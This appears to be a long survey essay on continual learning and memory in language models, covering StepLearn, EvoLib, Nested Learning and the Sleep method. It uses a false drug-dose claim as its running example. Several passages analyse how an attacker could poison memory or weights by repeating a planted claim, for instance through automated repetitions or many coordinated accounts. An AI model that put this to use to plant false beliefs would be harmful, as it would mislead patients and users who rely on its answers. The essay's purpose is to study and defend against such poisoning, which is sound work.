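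LongMemEval tests whether a system remembers what it was told, but not whether it can recognize false information. On questions about changed information, the newer answer is correct. Hindsight raised the model's score on these questions from 60.3% to 84.6%, but a system that always used the latest statement would also do well on them.

Hindsight has little protection against a false statement. "The maximum dose is 20 mg" is a statement about the outside world, so it would probably go into the world collection, where records have no confidence scores. Only opinions have scores, and the rule for changing them is crude. A language model classifies how each new fact affects an opinion. The score rises by a fixed step α if the fact supports the opinion, falls by α if it weakens the opinion, and falls by 2α if it contradicts the opinion. If α is 0.1 and the score starts at 0.5, four supporting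 reports raise it to 0.9, whether they come from four unconnected hospitals or are four copies of one memo. In the dose example, the Bayesian answer was 87% for the four hospitals and 0.9% for the copied memo.

*Closing the Feedback Loop* notes that when an opinion's score drops, Hindsight can't reconstruct why. It also objects that Hindsight changes its opinions according to whether facts agree with one another and never checks them against outcomes. Users can set how sceptical a Hindsight agent is on a scale from 1 to 5, but the setting applies to the whole agent, not to particular sources. Latimer and colleagues kept it neutral in their benchmarks, which measured recall, so the results don't show whether the confidence scores are any good.

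### How StepLearn tests a rule before keeping it

*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, a system that checks stored rules against what happens. StepLearn works with agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link on a website.

After each action, a fixed program compares what the agent observed before and after. If the page changed, an error appeared or the agent made no progress for two steps, a small second model examines what happened and may propose one rule. A rule consists of a condition, a policy and some predicted effects, together with the signs that would count against it. In one recorded case, an agent that was looking for a customer's past orders clicked a shop's "My Account" link. The second model wrote this rule:

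- **Condition:** the agent is on the shop's home page or a list page and wants to open the customer's account area.
- **Policy:** click the account link.
- **Predicted effects:** the web address changes, and the agent gets closer to its goal.
- **Evidence against:** an error appears.

StepLearn makes two copies of each new rule. One goes into runtime memory, where the agent can use it from the next step until the episode ends. The other goes into candidate memory, which the agent can't see. If the candidate passes a test, StepLearn moves it to verified memory, where the agent can use it in any later episode.

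StepLearn tests candidate rules while the agent works on later tasks. When the agent chooses an action, StepLearn looks for candidates that match the website, the kind of page and the type of action. It freezes their predictions before the action happens, so nobody can adjust a rule to fit the result. Afterwards, a fixed program compares the predictions with the outcome and records support, a contradiction or no verdict (for example, when feedback is missing).

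An episode that helped produce a rule never counts as evidence for it, because the second model wrote the rule to fit that episode. If the model proposes the same rule again in another episode, StepLearn merges the two versions and adds the new episode to the rule's sources, but not to its support. Every other episode can contribute at most one verdict, so ten clicks on the same link in one attempt count as one observation.

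Let n be the number of episodes with a verdict on a rule and n⁺ the number that supported it. StepLearn promotes the rule when

n⁺ ≥ m and n⁺/n ≥ ρ

where m is the minimum support and ρ is the minimum precision, the share of verdicts in the rule's favour. Suppose m = 2 and ρ = 0.8, and the first verdict goes against the rule:

| Episode | Verdict | Support | Precision | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
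| 1 | Contradiction | 0 of 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Support | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | Support | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | No |
| 4 | Support | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | No |
| 5 | Support | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | Yes |

The rule has enough support by the third episode, but it needs two more successes to make up for the early failure. Zhao and colleagues used m = 2 and a lower precision threshold of 0.67, which would promote the rule after three successes in four episodes. StepLearn keeps monitoring rules after promotion and stops offering them to the agent if enough evidence accumulates against them.

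A rule passes immediately if it succeeds in its first two episodes, but two successes are not much evidence. A useless rule that predicts something that happens in half of all episodes anyway has a 25% chance of passing after two verdicts and about a 31% chance of passing within five. The test does not compare how often the effect occurs with and without the policy, and an effect that is equally common either way has a likelihood ratio of 1. Because StepLearn matches candidates by the kind of page and the type of action, a click on some other link might count as a trial of the "My Account" rule. Zhao and colleagues leave the question of whether a policy causes better results to future work.

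### What the promotion test adds

Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 tasks from the WebArena-Lite benchmark, which use websites such as a shop and a discussion forum, and on 134 household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark, which the agent carries out through text commands. The agent attempted every task five times. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes with two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-35B. EvoTest, the strongest competing method, revises the agent's configuration between episodes. The last three rows show StepLearn with one part removed.

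| | WebArena-Lite, GPT-5-mini | ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | WebArena-Lite, Qwen | ALFWorld, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning between episodes | 46.5 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| EvoTest | 55.6 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 83.9 |
| StepLearn | 59.9 | 84.0 | 57.8 | 88.1 |
| Rules written only after each episode | 56.6 | 81.6 | 49.8 | 86.9 |
| No use of new rules within the episode | 56.8 | 81.8 | 51.2 | 87.2 |
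| No removal of unhelpful rules | 57.0 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 84.2 |

StepLearn came first in all four settings, and the second model accounted for only about 4 to 5% of the cost of the GPT-5-mini runs. StepLearn's smallest lead over EvoTest was 2.2 points, or about 17 of 775 episodes.

None of these experiments measures the effect of the promotion test, because Zhao and colleagues' ablations don't include a version of StepLearn that puts every new rule straight into lasting memory. The results do support learning during an episode, especially on websites with the Qwen model, and removing rules that turn out badly. Without removal, the success rate with GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. If bad rules caused that drop, the promotion test alone had not kept them out.

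Some of the gains may not come from tested rules. On WebArena-Lite, the agent could also see up to two examples from earlier successful episodes, which StepLearn stored without a promotion test. On ALFWorld with GPT-5-mini, StepLearn beat the agent without learning by 62 points, but removing any one part reduced that lead by at most 7.6 points. The StepLearn agent's prompt there also included general advice on how to find, change and place objects, which could explain part of the gap if the agent without learning lacked it. StepLearn's success rate was already 85.1% in the first round and did not rise steadily after that. The clearest improvement with practice was on WebArena-Lite with Qwen, where the success rate rose from 54.8% to 61.9% over the five rounds.

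### EvoLib's comparison of attempts

*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that StepLearn's test lacks. Its system, EvoLib, stores two kinds of entry. Skills are reusable pieces of a solution, such as a function in a program, and insights are short lessons about mistakes. The model makes several attempts at each new problem, with a different sample of entries in its context each time, then scores each attempt from 0 to 1. For programming problems, it writes its own test cases and counts how many each attempt passes.

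EvoLib credits an entry for its effect on later attempts, using what Xu and colleagues call Future Information Gain. This is the logarithm of the average score of attempts that had the entry in context, minus the logarithm of the average score of those that didn't. If two attempts with a certain skill score 0.9 and 0.7, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.3, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. If the skill makes no difference on the next problem, its gain there is 0, and its average gain falls to 0.35. A skill also gets credit when the attempt that first produced it scored better than the other attempts at the same problem. Entries with higher weights are more likely to appear in future contexts. An entry that stops helping appears less and less often, but EvoLib never deletes it.

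When a new EvoLib entry closely resembles an old one, the model may also merge them into a more general entry, which provides some of the compression Patel wants. Performance fell when Xu and colleagues turned off merging, and also when they gave all entries equal weight. Merging suits programming skills better than facts about the world. If a model merged one hospital's 20 mg limit with a report of a national change, the merged entry might omit where the limit applied.

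On hard programming tasks, EvoLib raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 29.7% to 40.8%. Making many attempts without memory and keeping the one with the best score reached 37.2% at the same cost. On problems from a mathematics competition, o4-mini scored 57.0% alone, 74.2% with many attempts and 77.4% with EvoLib. Most of the improvement in both cases therefore came from trying more than once, and a smaller part came from memory. The gain from memory was clearer on planning tasks that the agent could attempt only once each, where success rose from 62.8% to 72.8%.

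EvoLib depends on the model's ability to judge its own work. On the planning tasks, the model's scores separated good attempts from bad ones almost perfectly. They were less reliable on the hard programming tasks, at 67% where chance would be 50%. EvoLib still helped there, probably because it averages over many problems. Xu and colleagues accept that the method works best when checking a solution is easier than producing one.

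### Interference between records

Keeping the weights frozen protects what the model learned in training, but stored records can still interfere with one another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned skills from a series of code-repair tasks. Its average performance was 0.713 when it could use every stored skill on every task, and 0.816 when it could fetch only skills from the same family of tasks from the same store. Across 27 further runs, the restricted memory beat the shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never learned anything by 0.055. Sharing every skill was therefore slightly worse on average than learning nothing, although each skill had passed tests before it was stored. The hospital's dose rule could cause similar harm if the system fetched it for patients elsewhere.

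*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of tasks can hide such problems. It compared task sequences built so that earlier solutions would be useful later with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee this. The controlled sequences showed clearly which memory designs were better at learning and reusing new skills. In ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often brought little benefit and sometimes made agents worse. A design can therefore look good at gaining skills while its memories harm performance elsewhere. StepLearn's benchmarks repeated each task five times, which favours memory in much the same way as the controlled sequences, although StepLearn already did well in the first round.

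Other recent tests also had mixed results. *SCLATE* (2026) compared memory systems across ten models, and every system did better than no memory. But in 11 of 50 cases, scores fell when a separate memory system was added to the notes and skills that the agent software already kept. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, with memories that ranged from a full conversation history to automatically extracted facts. The agents often overfitted to what they had just observed, which is the same error as giving too much weight to one user's report.

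### A claim with no outcome to check

The drug claim doesn't fit StepLearn's test. The condition (a user asks for the maximum dose) and the policy (answer 20 mg) are easy to write, but nothing in the conversation shows whether the answer was right. A user who thanks the model may be misinformed, and the system gets no information about how the patient is a week later. If the system treated a lack of complaints as support, it would promote whatever its users already believed.

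EvoLib would have trouble too, because for reasoning problems it scores answers mainly by a majority vote among the model's own attempts. Those attempts all come from the same weights, so if the model learned 40 mg in training, the vote would probably favour 40 mg, however many attempts the model made.

StepLearn could learn the more useful rule of opening the regulator's page before giving a dose. The agent can observe whether the page loads and contains a current limit. The label would then settle the question, and the successful episodes would be evidence only that looking it up works. For a claim that no available document settles, such as a side effect that several nurses have noticed, the system would still have to judge the sources.

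StepLearn's way of counting evidence is easier to carry over. But it counts episodes, and two episodes may be attempts at the same task or conversations started by the same attacker. To count hospitals properly, a system would have to know which accounts belong to which hospital and whether the hospitals got their information from the same source.

Runtime memory also depends on mistakes doing little harm. If a new rule is wrong, the agent makes a useless click or fails a benchmark task. But if a system is given a wrong dose and acts on it in the same conversation, it may harm someone. Even temporary use would need limits, and the system might do best to tell the user that it has one unconfirmed report and suggest checking the label.

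### Records that the system does not fetch

A stored record changes only the answers for which the system fetches it. If someone asks for the drug's maximum dose, a search by keyword or meaning should find the record. If a doctor asks the model to check a ward's treatment plan for risks, the search may look for "treatment plan" and "risks" and miss the record about a drug listed on the plan's third page. The model would then answer from its pretrained knowledge and treat the old 40 mg limit as safe.

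Hindsight's links between records help with some of these cases, because a search that finds one record about the drug can follow the links to others, but it still has to find the first one. A system can also search again at each step of its reasoning, though this takes more computation and the system has to detect when a search would help. Even when it retrieves the record, the model may still answer from what it learned in training if the two conflict.

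*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests this problem directly with news events, software changes and users' changing preferences. Some of its questions require a model to use new information that is relevant only by implication, or to combine several pieces of it. The tests revealed systematic failures both in systems that fetch records and in systems that train new information into the weights. Training the 20 mg limit into the weights would therefore not by itself ensure that the model used it when checking the ward's treatment plan.

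## The view that new information should pass slowly from fast memory to slow memory

A model can use knowledge in its weights without first looking it up in a stored record. Supporters of gradual transfer therefore want some new information to reach the weights, but only after it has spent time in a fast, temporary memory. This slow transfer is called consolidation, and the argument for it comes from a theory about the brain.

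### Two kinds of memory in the brain

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why the brain has both a fast and a slow memory store. The fast store, the hippocampus, records each new experience quickly. As Transformer explains, it uses groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite old ones. The slow store, the neocortex, learns gradually and uses the same connections for many memories. This helps it find what many experiences have in common, but also exposes it to the kind of interference that McCloskey and Cohen found in their network.

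McClelland and his colleagues illustrated the danger with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals, including that robins and canaries can fly. When they then trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the earlier examples, the network learned more slowly but forgot very little. Mixing works because the loss again includes errors on the old examples, so forgetting them increases the loss.

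According to the theory, the hippocampus keeps a new experience and replays it many times among other experiences, especially during sleep, and the neocortex changes a little with each replay.

The operator of a deployed model may not have the original training data to replay. UC San Diego's *sleep derived how artificial neural networks can avoid catastrophic forgetting* (2022) describes an attempt to do without it. Maxim Bazhenov and colleagues gave artificial networks periods of offline training with noisy input and a simple learning rule that needed no correct answers. The networks spontaneously replayed old memories and recovered the ability to do tasks they had forgotten.

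### Which memories should move

McClelland revised the theory in 2013, after experiments showed that rats could quickly learn new pairings of flavours and places in a layout they already knew. In his new simulations, a network quickly learned information that fitted what it already knew, with little interference. It had to learn slowly only when the information conflicted with that knowledge, as with the penguin.

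For a language model, this suggests that the dose of a new drug in a familiar class could enter the weights sooner than a changed limit for an old drug. But a claim can fit existing knowledge without being true. A plausible invented dose for the new drug would fit as well as the real one, while the real cut in the old drug's limit conflicts with what the model learned from thousands of pages.

In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) asked whether every memory should reach the slow store. Their model has three networks. The "teacher" represents the environment and turns 100 input numbers into one output, using fixed weights and adding random noise. The "student" represents the neocortex and has to learn the teacher's weights. The "notebook" represents the hippocampus. It is a Hopfield network, which can store a pattern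 after one exposure and later restore the whole pattern from part of it. The notebook stored 100 of the teacher's examples and replayed them to the student, whose weights changed slightly each time.

Sun and colleagues measured how well the student reproduced the stored examples and how well it predicted new ones. With a noiseless teacher, more replay improved both. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, replay improved the student's predictions at first and then made them worse, because the student began to learn the noise in the stored examples. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the signal, any replay could make predictions worse.

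A toy example with one weight shows why. Suppose the true weight varies between environments with variance S, and the notebook has a copy of it with noise of variance R. The student starts at zero and moves a fraction c of the way to the noisy copy. Its expected squared error is (1 − c)²S + c²R, which is smallest when c = S/(S + R). This value is the Kalman gain again, with S as the student's initial uncertainty.

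| Signal-to-noise ratio, S/R | Best fraction c | Error at the best fraction | Error after full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

Errors are given as multiples of the error from learning nothing. With a very noisy source, a full transfer produces 20 times the error of no transfer.

A low learning rate doesn't solve this by itself, because it only delays the point at which replay has to stop. At the rate Sun and colleagues used, 0.015, the one-weight student has moved the best fraction of the way to the noisy value for a ratio of 4 after about 107 replays. After 500, it has copied the noisy value almost exactly.

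To find that point, Sun and colleagues tried holding back a small share of the stored examples, such as 10%, from the student's training and stopping the replay when the student's error on them started to rise. The system can also estimate the noise from how quickly the student learns at first, since predictable teachers are easier to learn from.

In this theory, noise includes anything that the student can't observe. If one hospital limits the drug to 20 mg and the others allow 40 mg, the correct answer will seem to vary at random across questions that don't name the hospital. Under the theory, such a rule would stay in the fast store. By contrast, Sun and colleagues would completely consolidate the fact that Paris is the capital of France because it never varies, even though nobody could derive it from other facts.

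The theory could explain why some memories depend on the hippocampus permanently while others don't. Sun and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation inconclusive because it isn't yet clear how to measure the predictability of the material used in past experiments.

### Memory blocks that update at different rates

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, bring the idea of several learning speeds into a language model. They compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. A model's attention mechanism, which draws on the text in the context, adapts to every new token. Its feed-forward layers, which contain much of its pretrained knowledge, don't change at all after training. Nested Learning fills the gap between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward blocks:

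y_t = M_k(… M_2(M_1(x_t)))

Here x_t is the input at step t and y_t is the output. Each block M_ℓ has its own weights θ_ℓ and its own update interval C_ℓ. When the step number is a multiple of C_ℓ, the system changes the block's weights with the rule

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ_t η_t ∇L(θ_ℓ; x_t)

where the sum covers the last C_ℓ steps. At all other steps, the weights stay the same. If M_1 has an interval of 1,000 steps and M_2 an interval of 10,000, M_1 changes ten times for every change in M_2.

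A slow block in this design adds up the gradients from every step in an interval and then takes one step of its own. A false statement about the drug that appears once in 10,000 steps has little effect on the total, but if it appears in 500 places, it contributes 500 sets of gradients that mostly push in the same direction. Like the ordinary training loss, this update rule has no term for a statement's source.

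The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* describes Hope, the model the researchers built on these principles. Hope also has memory modules that store information according to how surprising it is to the model. These modules would therefore favour storing the claim that the drug's limit has halved, whether or not it is true. Hope, with 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, had a lower loss and higher benchmark scores than a standard transformer and several newer designs, although its lead over the best of them was small.

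*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says he thinks the results don't resolve forgetting, but suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce interference. He also warns that people trust current models partly because their weights are static, so what worked yesterday should work today.

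### How a sleep phase moves knowledge

Updating blocks at different rates postpones forgetting, but a slow block can still lose old knowledge when it updates. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a sleep phase, in which the model takes in no new text and moves recent knowledge into fresh weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced the June paper to a wider audience on 27 October 2026. The method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that humans define, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out, though some readers thought it meant that the model makes itself smarter without supervision.

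The fresh weights come from a design called a mixture of experts. Each block contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process a given input. During sleep, the system adds an expert to a slower block. The new expert is low-rank, like the LoRA adapters described earlier, so it has relatively few weights. In practice, the spare experts can exist from the start, switched off until needed.

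A transfer begins when a faster block is due for an update. In the example above, this happens every 1,000 steps, so M_1 sends knowledge to M_2 ten times before M_2 changes its main weights. Each transfer has three steps: compute, consolidate and update.

In the compute step, the system adds up the gradients and works out the new weights for the faster block but doesn't install them yet, so the running model still contains the knowledge the update might overwrite.

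In the consolidate step, the system trains a student version of the model to reproduce what a teacher version does. The teacher is the running model in its old state. The student has the new weights in the faster block, with that block's temporary experts cleared, and a new expert in the slower block. The system trains only this new expert and freezes all the other weights to protect what they contain.

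In the update step, the system installs the new weights in the running model, clears the faster block's temporary experts and switches on the new expert in the slower block. The faster block then has room for new information.

### What the distillation loss measures

Behrouz and colleagues call the consolidate step "knowledge seeding". It is a form of distillation, but the student has more capacity than the teacher, whereas developers usually distil a large model into a smaller one. The teacher T writes a set of texts D, each with an opening x and a continuation y. The distillation loss for the student S is

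L = (1 − λ) E_{(x,y)∼D}[F(T‖S)(y|x)] + λ E_{x∼D} E_{y∼S(·|x)}[F(T‖S)(y|x)]

F measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are. The first term compares them on text that the teacher wrote, and the second on text that the student wrote. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. The second term matters because the student will have to continue from its own words in use.

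Suppose the teacher gives "20 mg" a probability of 0.9 and "40 mg" a probability of 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. If F is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, the gap is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The gap falls to zero when the student also gives "20 mg" 0.9. The calculation is the same whether the real limit is 20 mg or 40 mg.

Matching the probabilities wasn't enough in practice. Behrouz and colleagues found that the student had access to the knowledge but used it poorly, so they added an imitation exercise. The student receives the beginning of a text by the teacher, writes a continuation and earns the reward

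r = γ r_sem + (1 − γ) r_abs

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1. A separate, frozen model sets r_sem to 1 if the two continuations mean the same and 0 if they don't. The other part, r_abs, measures literal similarity. It is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and it drops to 0 if the number of edits is too high. If the teacher wrote "The maximum dose is 20 mg" and the student writes "40", one word in six is different. Counting each word as a token, r_abs could still be 0.83, which is why the separate check on meaning is useful. The complete objective combines this reward with the distillation loss. Both terms reward the student for being faithful to the teacher.

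### SEAL and dreaming

After the transfer, the model goes through a dreaming stage, in which it trains on text it has written itself. Behrouz and colleagues based this stage on SEAL, a method Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that the aim is for a model to be able to turn a new input into synthetic training data and learn from it permanently.

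SEAL has the model write its own training material from a passage, such as a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model is fine-tuned on this material and then answers questions without seeing the passage. If the copy does better than before, the original model gets a reward for writing that material, so it gradually learns to write more effective training material. From a notice about the drug, it might write that 30 mg a day is now above the limit. Training on that statement could make the weights more useful for checking a treatment plan than training on the notice alone.

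SEAL trains a separate copy of the model for each piece of material, which takes a lot of compute and limits how many pieces it can try. Repeated rounds of self-training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, a risk that Zweiger and colleagues raised themselves.

The Sleep method consolidates recent knowledge first, which is meant to reduce the damage from later self-training. The model then writes its own training material, called "dreams". While it writes, the router in each block picks one extra expert at random to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system scores each dream by the gradient it would produce in training. It keeps the highest-scoring dreams, along with a few random ones for variety, and discards the rest to save compute in the next step, which trains a copy of the model on each remaining dream. A dream earns a reward of 1 if the copy's performance on a task improves and 0 if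 it doesn't.

Selection by gradient favours text that would change the model a lot. As the calculation for ordinary training showed, the gradient is largest for the tokens a model least expects. A dream about the 20 mg limit might therefore score highly in a model that had learned 40 mg, even if the limit had never changed.

### What the experiments found

The clearest comparison with SEAL used passages from SQuAD, a set of reading questions based on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without access to the passage, after learning from one passage or 200.

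| | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep with two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Dreaming made the biggest difference. Without it, the Sleep method lost 13 points on single passages and 10 points on the larger set. Consolidation on its own beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 2 to 4 points. The full method beat SEAL by 3 points on the larger set, or about 29 of the 974 questions. Most of the gain therefore came from rewriting the information, as SEAL does, rather than from slow transfer between memories. The table also does not measure forgetting under repeated updates, because the models learned the 200 passages in a single training run.

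A test with two languages is more relevant to forgetting. The models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, neither of which had appeared in their training. When they learned the languages one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its benefit. Supervised fine-tuning did even worse on at least one of the languages. With three consolidation stages, the Sleep model did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, and results improved with each added stage. This is the best evidence that consolidation itself reduces interference.

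Other results support the same conclusion. As models learned to sort text into a growing number of categories, Sleep retained more than both elastic weight consolidation and Hope without distillation. On BABILong, which hides facts in very long texts, it scored close to perfect up to 10 million tokens, although only after fine-tuning for the test. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, a model with 8 billion weights improved from 73.8% to 79.2%, from 68.1% to 69.0%, and from 42.4% to 46.1%. Leaving out the new experts reduced these scores by only about one point each.

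On visual puzzles, Sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%. But the test used eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the gap is three attempts out of 40. Behrouz and colleagues had also removed puzzles that the model couldn't solve under standard settings.

For the same number of training steps, the Sleep method takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. But Behrouz and colleagues report that fine-tuning needs roughly four times as long as Sleep to reach the same mathematics scores, so the extra time per step may be worthwhile. The models they trained had at most 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

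### Sleep as extra computation

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "sleep", but for a simpler process. Its model combines attention with fast weights, a memory of fixed size. When the context window is full, the model processes the text N more times, updates the fast weights with a rule learned in training, and clears the window. More passes helped most on problems that required many steps of reasoning about text that was no longer in the window.

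In November, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, applied the extra passes to the key-value cache of ordinary transformers. On unfamiliar code, models that made two passes in total matched a model without sleep while using 2.10 times fewer tokens of context, and models that made four passes used 2.39 times fewer. Before their first sleep, when they had little context to use, the models with sleep predicted slightly worse than the ordinary model. Lee and colleagues suggest that these models adapt better to new context and rely less on memorised knowledge. This helps if the context is correct, but it could do harm when a user is wrong about a drug.

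### What happens to the drug claim

Behrouz and colleagues' method doesn't test whether new information is true or where it came from. Step counts determine when a transfer happens, and the distillation loss compares the student only with the teacher. The task used to reward dreams could in principle check facts, but in the SQuAD experiment the correct answers came from the passage itself. If a passage gave the drug's limit as 20 mg, the model would be rewarded for answering 20 mg, whether or not that was correct.

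The method therefore does not distinguish between the four situations behind the drug claim. A real change, a mistake, a local rule and a planted claim would all move into the slower block on the same schedule. The only filter is whatever judgement the model had already applied. If the model read the user's remark and still answered that the limit is probably 40 mg, the student would learn to give that answer, but if the model accepted the remark, the student would learn to accept it too.

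The local rule has an extra problem because the text the model writes during sleep may not mention the hospital. The student could then learn "20 mg" as a general answer, although the teacher got it from a conversation about one ward.

Dreaming could make a false claim harder to remove. If the model writes that 30 mg is an overdose and that older prescriptions are unsafe, and then trains on those sentences, either claim can remain after the limit itself is corrected. Separate experts offer some protection, since an operator could switch off the expert that the system added after an attack. But this would also remove everything else the model learned in that period, and it would help only until further transfers and dreams spread the claim to other weights. Search Engine Journal adds that if Google used this design in its products, the models' knowledge would change on a cycle that nobody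 outside the company could see.

Unlike an immediate update, slow transfer leaves time for more evidence to appear before the claim reaches the slower block. The regulator might publish a new label, an unconnected hospital might report the same change, or the nurse might notice her mistake. The Sleep method doesn't use the delay to look for such evidence, but a developer could add a check for it at the start of each sleep phase.

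Anthropic already does something similar with notes outside the weights. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports on a process, also named dreaming, in which a Claude model reviews its notes between sessions. In one experiment, a model playing Pokémon Red had noted that a building stood on the east side of a mountain, when it was on the west. Misled by the note, the model fell from the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. In another run from the same notes, the model first checked them against the exact log of the session and corrected the error. It then reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

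This check worked because the log contained the original evidence, which the note had misrepresented. For the drug claim, the system could use a log to confirm that the nurse said "20 mg", but not that she was right. To check the dose itself, it would have to consult a source beyond its own experience, such as the current label.

### A false claim that many people repeat

Even without a check, slow learning removes some errors. Users' unrelated mistakes about a dose, for example, tend to cancel out over a long interval. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the users share, such as a planted claim or a copied mistake. Suppose each of 100 users is wrong by about 10 mg for reasons of their own, and all of them are also wrong by about 5 mg because they read the same memo. The typical error of their average is √(10²/100 + 5²), or 5.1 mg. With 10,000 users it is still 5.0 mg.

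A small step size only delays the effect of repetition, as in the earlier calculation with two tokens. If a slow store moves 0.1% of the remaining distance towards a claim each time the claim appears, it covers 63% of the distance after 1,000 repetitions and 99% after 5,000, and an attacker can automate the repetitions. If the store also receives one correct statement for every three planted ones, it still settles about 75% of the way towards the false claim.

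A developer can resist this by mixing in old documents, as the theory of complementary learning systems recommends. With 99 old pages for every new report, as in the earlier pretraining example, the 20 mg figure stays near 1%. This stops the attacker, but it also keeps the model from learning the regulator's real notice until enough people have repeated it. Replay prevents interference by giving old knowledge a large share of the training, whether or not that knowledge is still correct.

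Some systems use repetition to decide what to move into long-term memory. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), for example, describes agents that keep recent prompts and responses in a medium-term store and move those they judge "frequent or significant" to a long-term one. This saves computation when users often ask the same thing, and in the benchmark the system could reuse a stored response for 47.7% of prompts. But it could also move a mistake into the long-term store if the mistake comes up often.

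Sun and colleagues' theory predicts that the brain should consolidate frequent misinformation less than "rare gems from a wise source", because only the gems help to predict the world. They add that this prediction would fail if the brain used frequency as a shortcut for judging what is predictable.

Their own method of holding back examples could fail in the same way. If 300 copies of a false claim are in the notebook and the system holds back 30 of them, the student will predict those 30 perfectly after learning from the rest, and the claim will seem as reliable as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. GATES, a related method that Behrouz and colleagues describe, has a similar limit. It samples several answers from a model that has read a document and uses their agreement to decide what to learn. This can catch a misreading of the document but not a mistake in the document itself.

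A better test would hold back whole sources instead of random examples. The system could learn the 20 mg limit from some hospitals' reports and consolidate it only if the limit also predicted what other hospitals' labels and pharmacists stated. A rule that held in only one hospital, or a claim planted through a single group of accounts, would fail this test and stay in the fast store. The test would still miss an error from a memo that had reached every hospital.

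## The view that a model can learn whom to trust and keep everything in one store

Holding back whole sources shows whether a source's statements predict anything beyond themselves. Ordinary training might teach a model the same thing without a specially designed test. If the regulator's pages help predict thousands of other documents but a certain forum's posts don't, a model that learns more from the regulator's pages will make fewer errors on the rest of its training data. After release, such a model could keep learning with everything in one set of weights. Each new statement would change its answers by an amount that depended on the source, so the system would need neither a separate memory nor a schedule for moving claims between memories. It also wouldn't rely on a database search, which could miss the 20 mg limit when a doctor asks about a ward's treatment plan.

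The training loss has no term for a text's source, as the calculation for ordinary training showed. But most texts contain some clue to their source, and the effect of an update on later answers depends on which weights the model uses to process the text. Training on two sentences can make them equally predictable but affect the answers to questions about them quite differently.

### An experiment with a reliable and an unreliable tag

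In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this effect in Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz". A short definition linked the alias to the person, for example "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag that stands for the source. It was a random six-character string, so the model had no reason to trust or distrust it beforehand.

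Six questions about each person covered gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. The answers always fitted the person in the definition if it had the reliable tag, so xyz was a queen. They never fitted if it had the unreliable tag, so a definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. Every definition and every question was a separate training text, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

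The researchers trained the model in two stages, with different people in each:

| Stage | Share of the people | Definitions in training | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | Reliable tag, always right | Yes |
| First | 25% | Unreliable tag, always wrong | Yes |
| First | 10% | None | Yes, with aliases |
| First | 10% | None | Yes, with real names |
| Second | 8% | Reliable tag, right | No |
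| Second | 8% | Unreliable tag, but right | No |
| Second | 8% | New tag, right | No |
| Neither | 6% | None | No |

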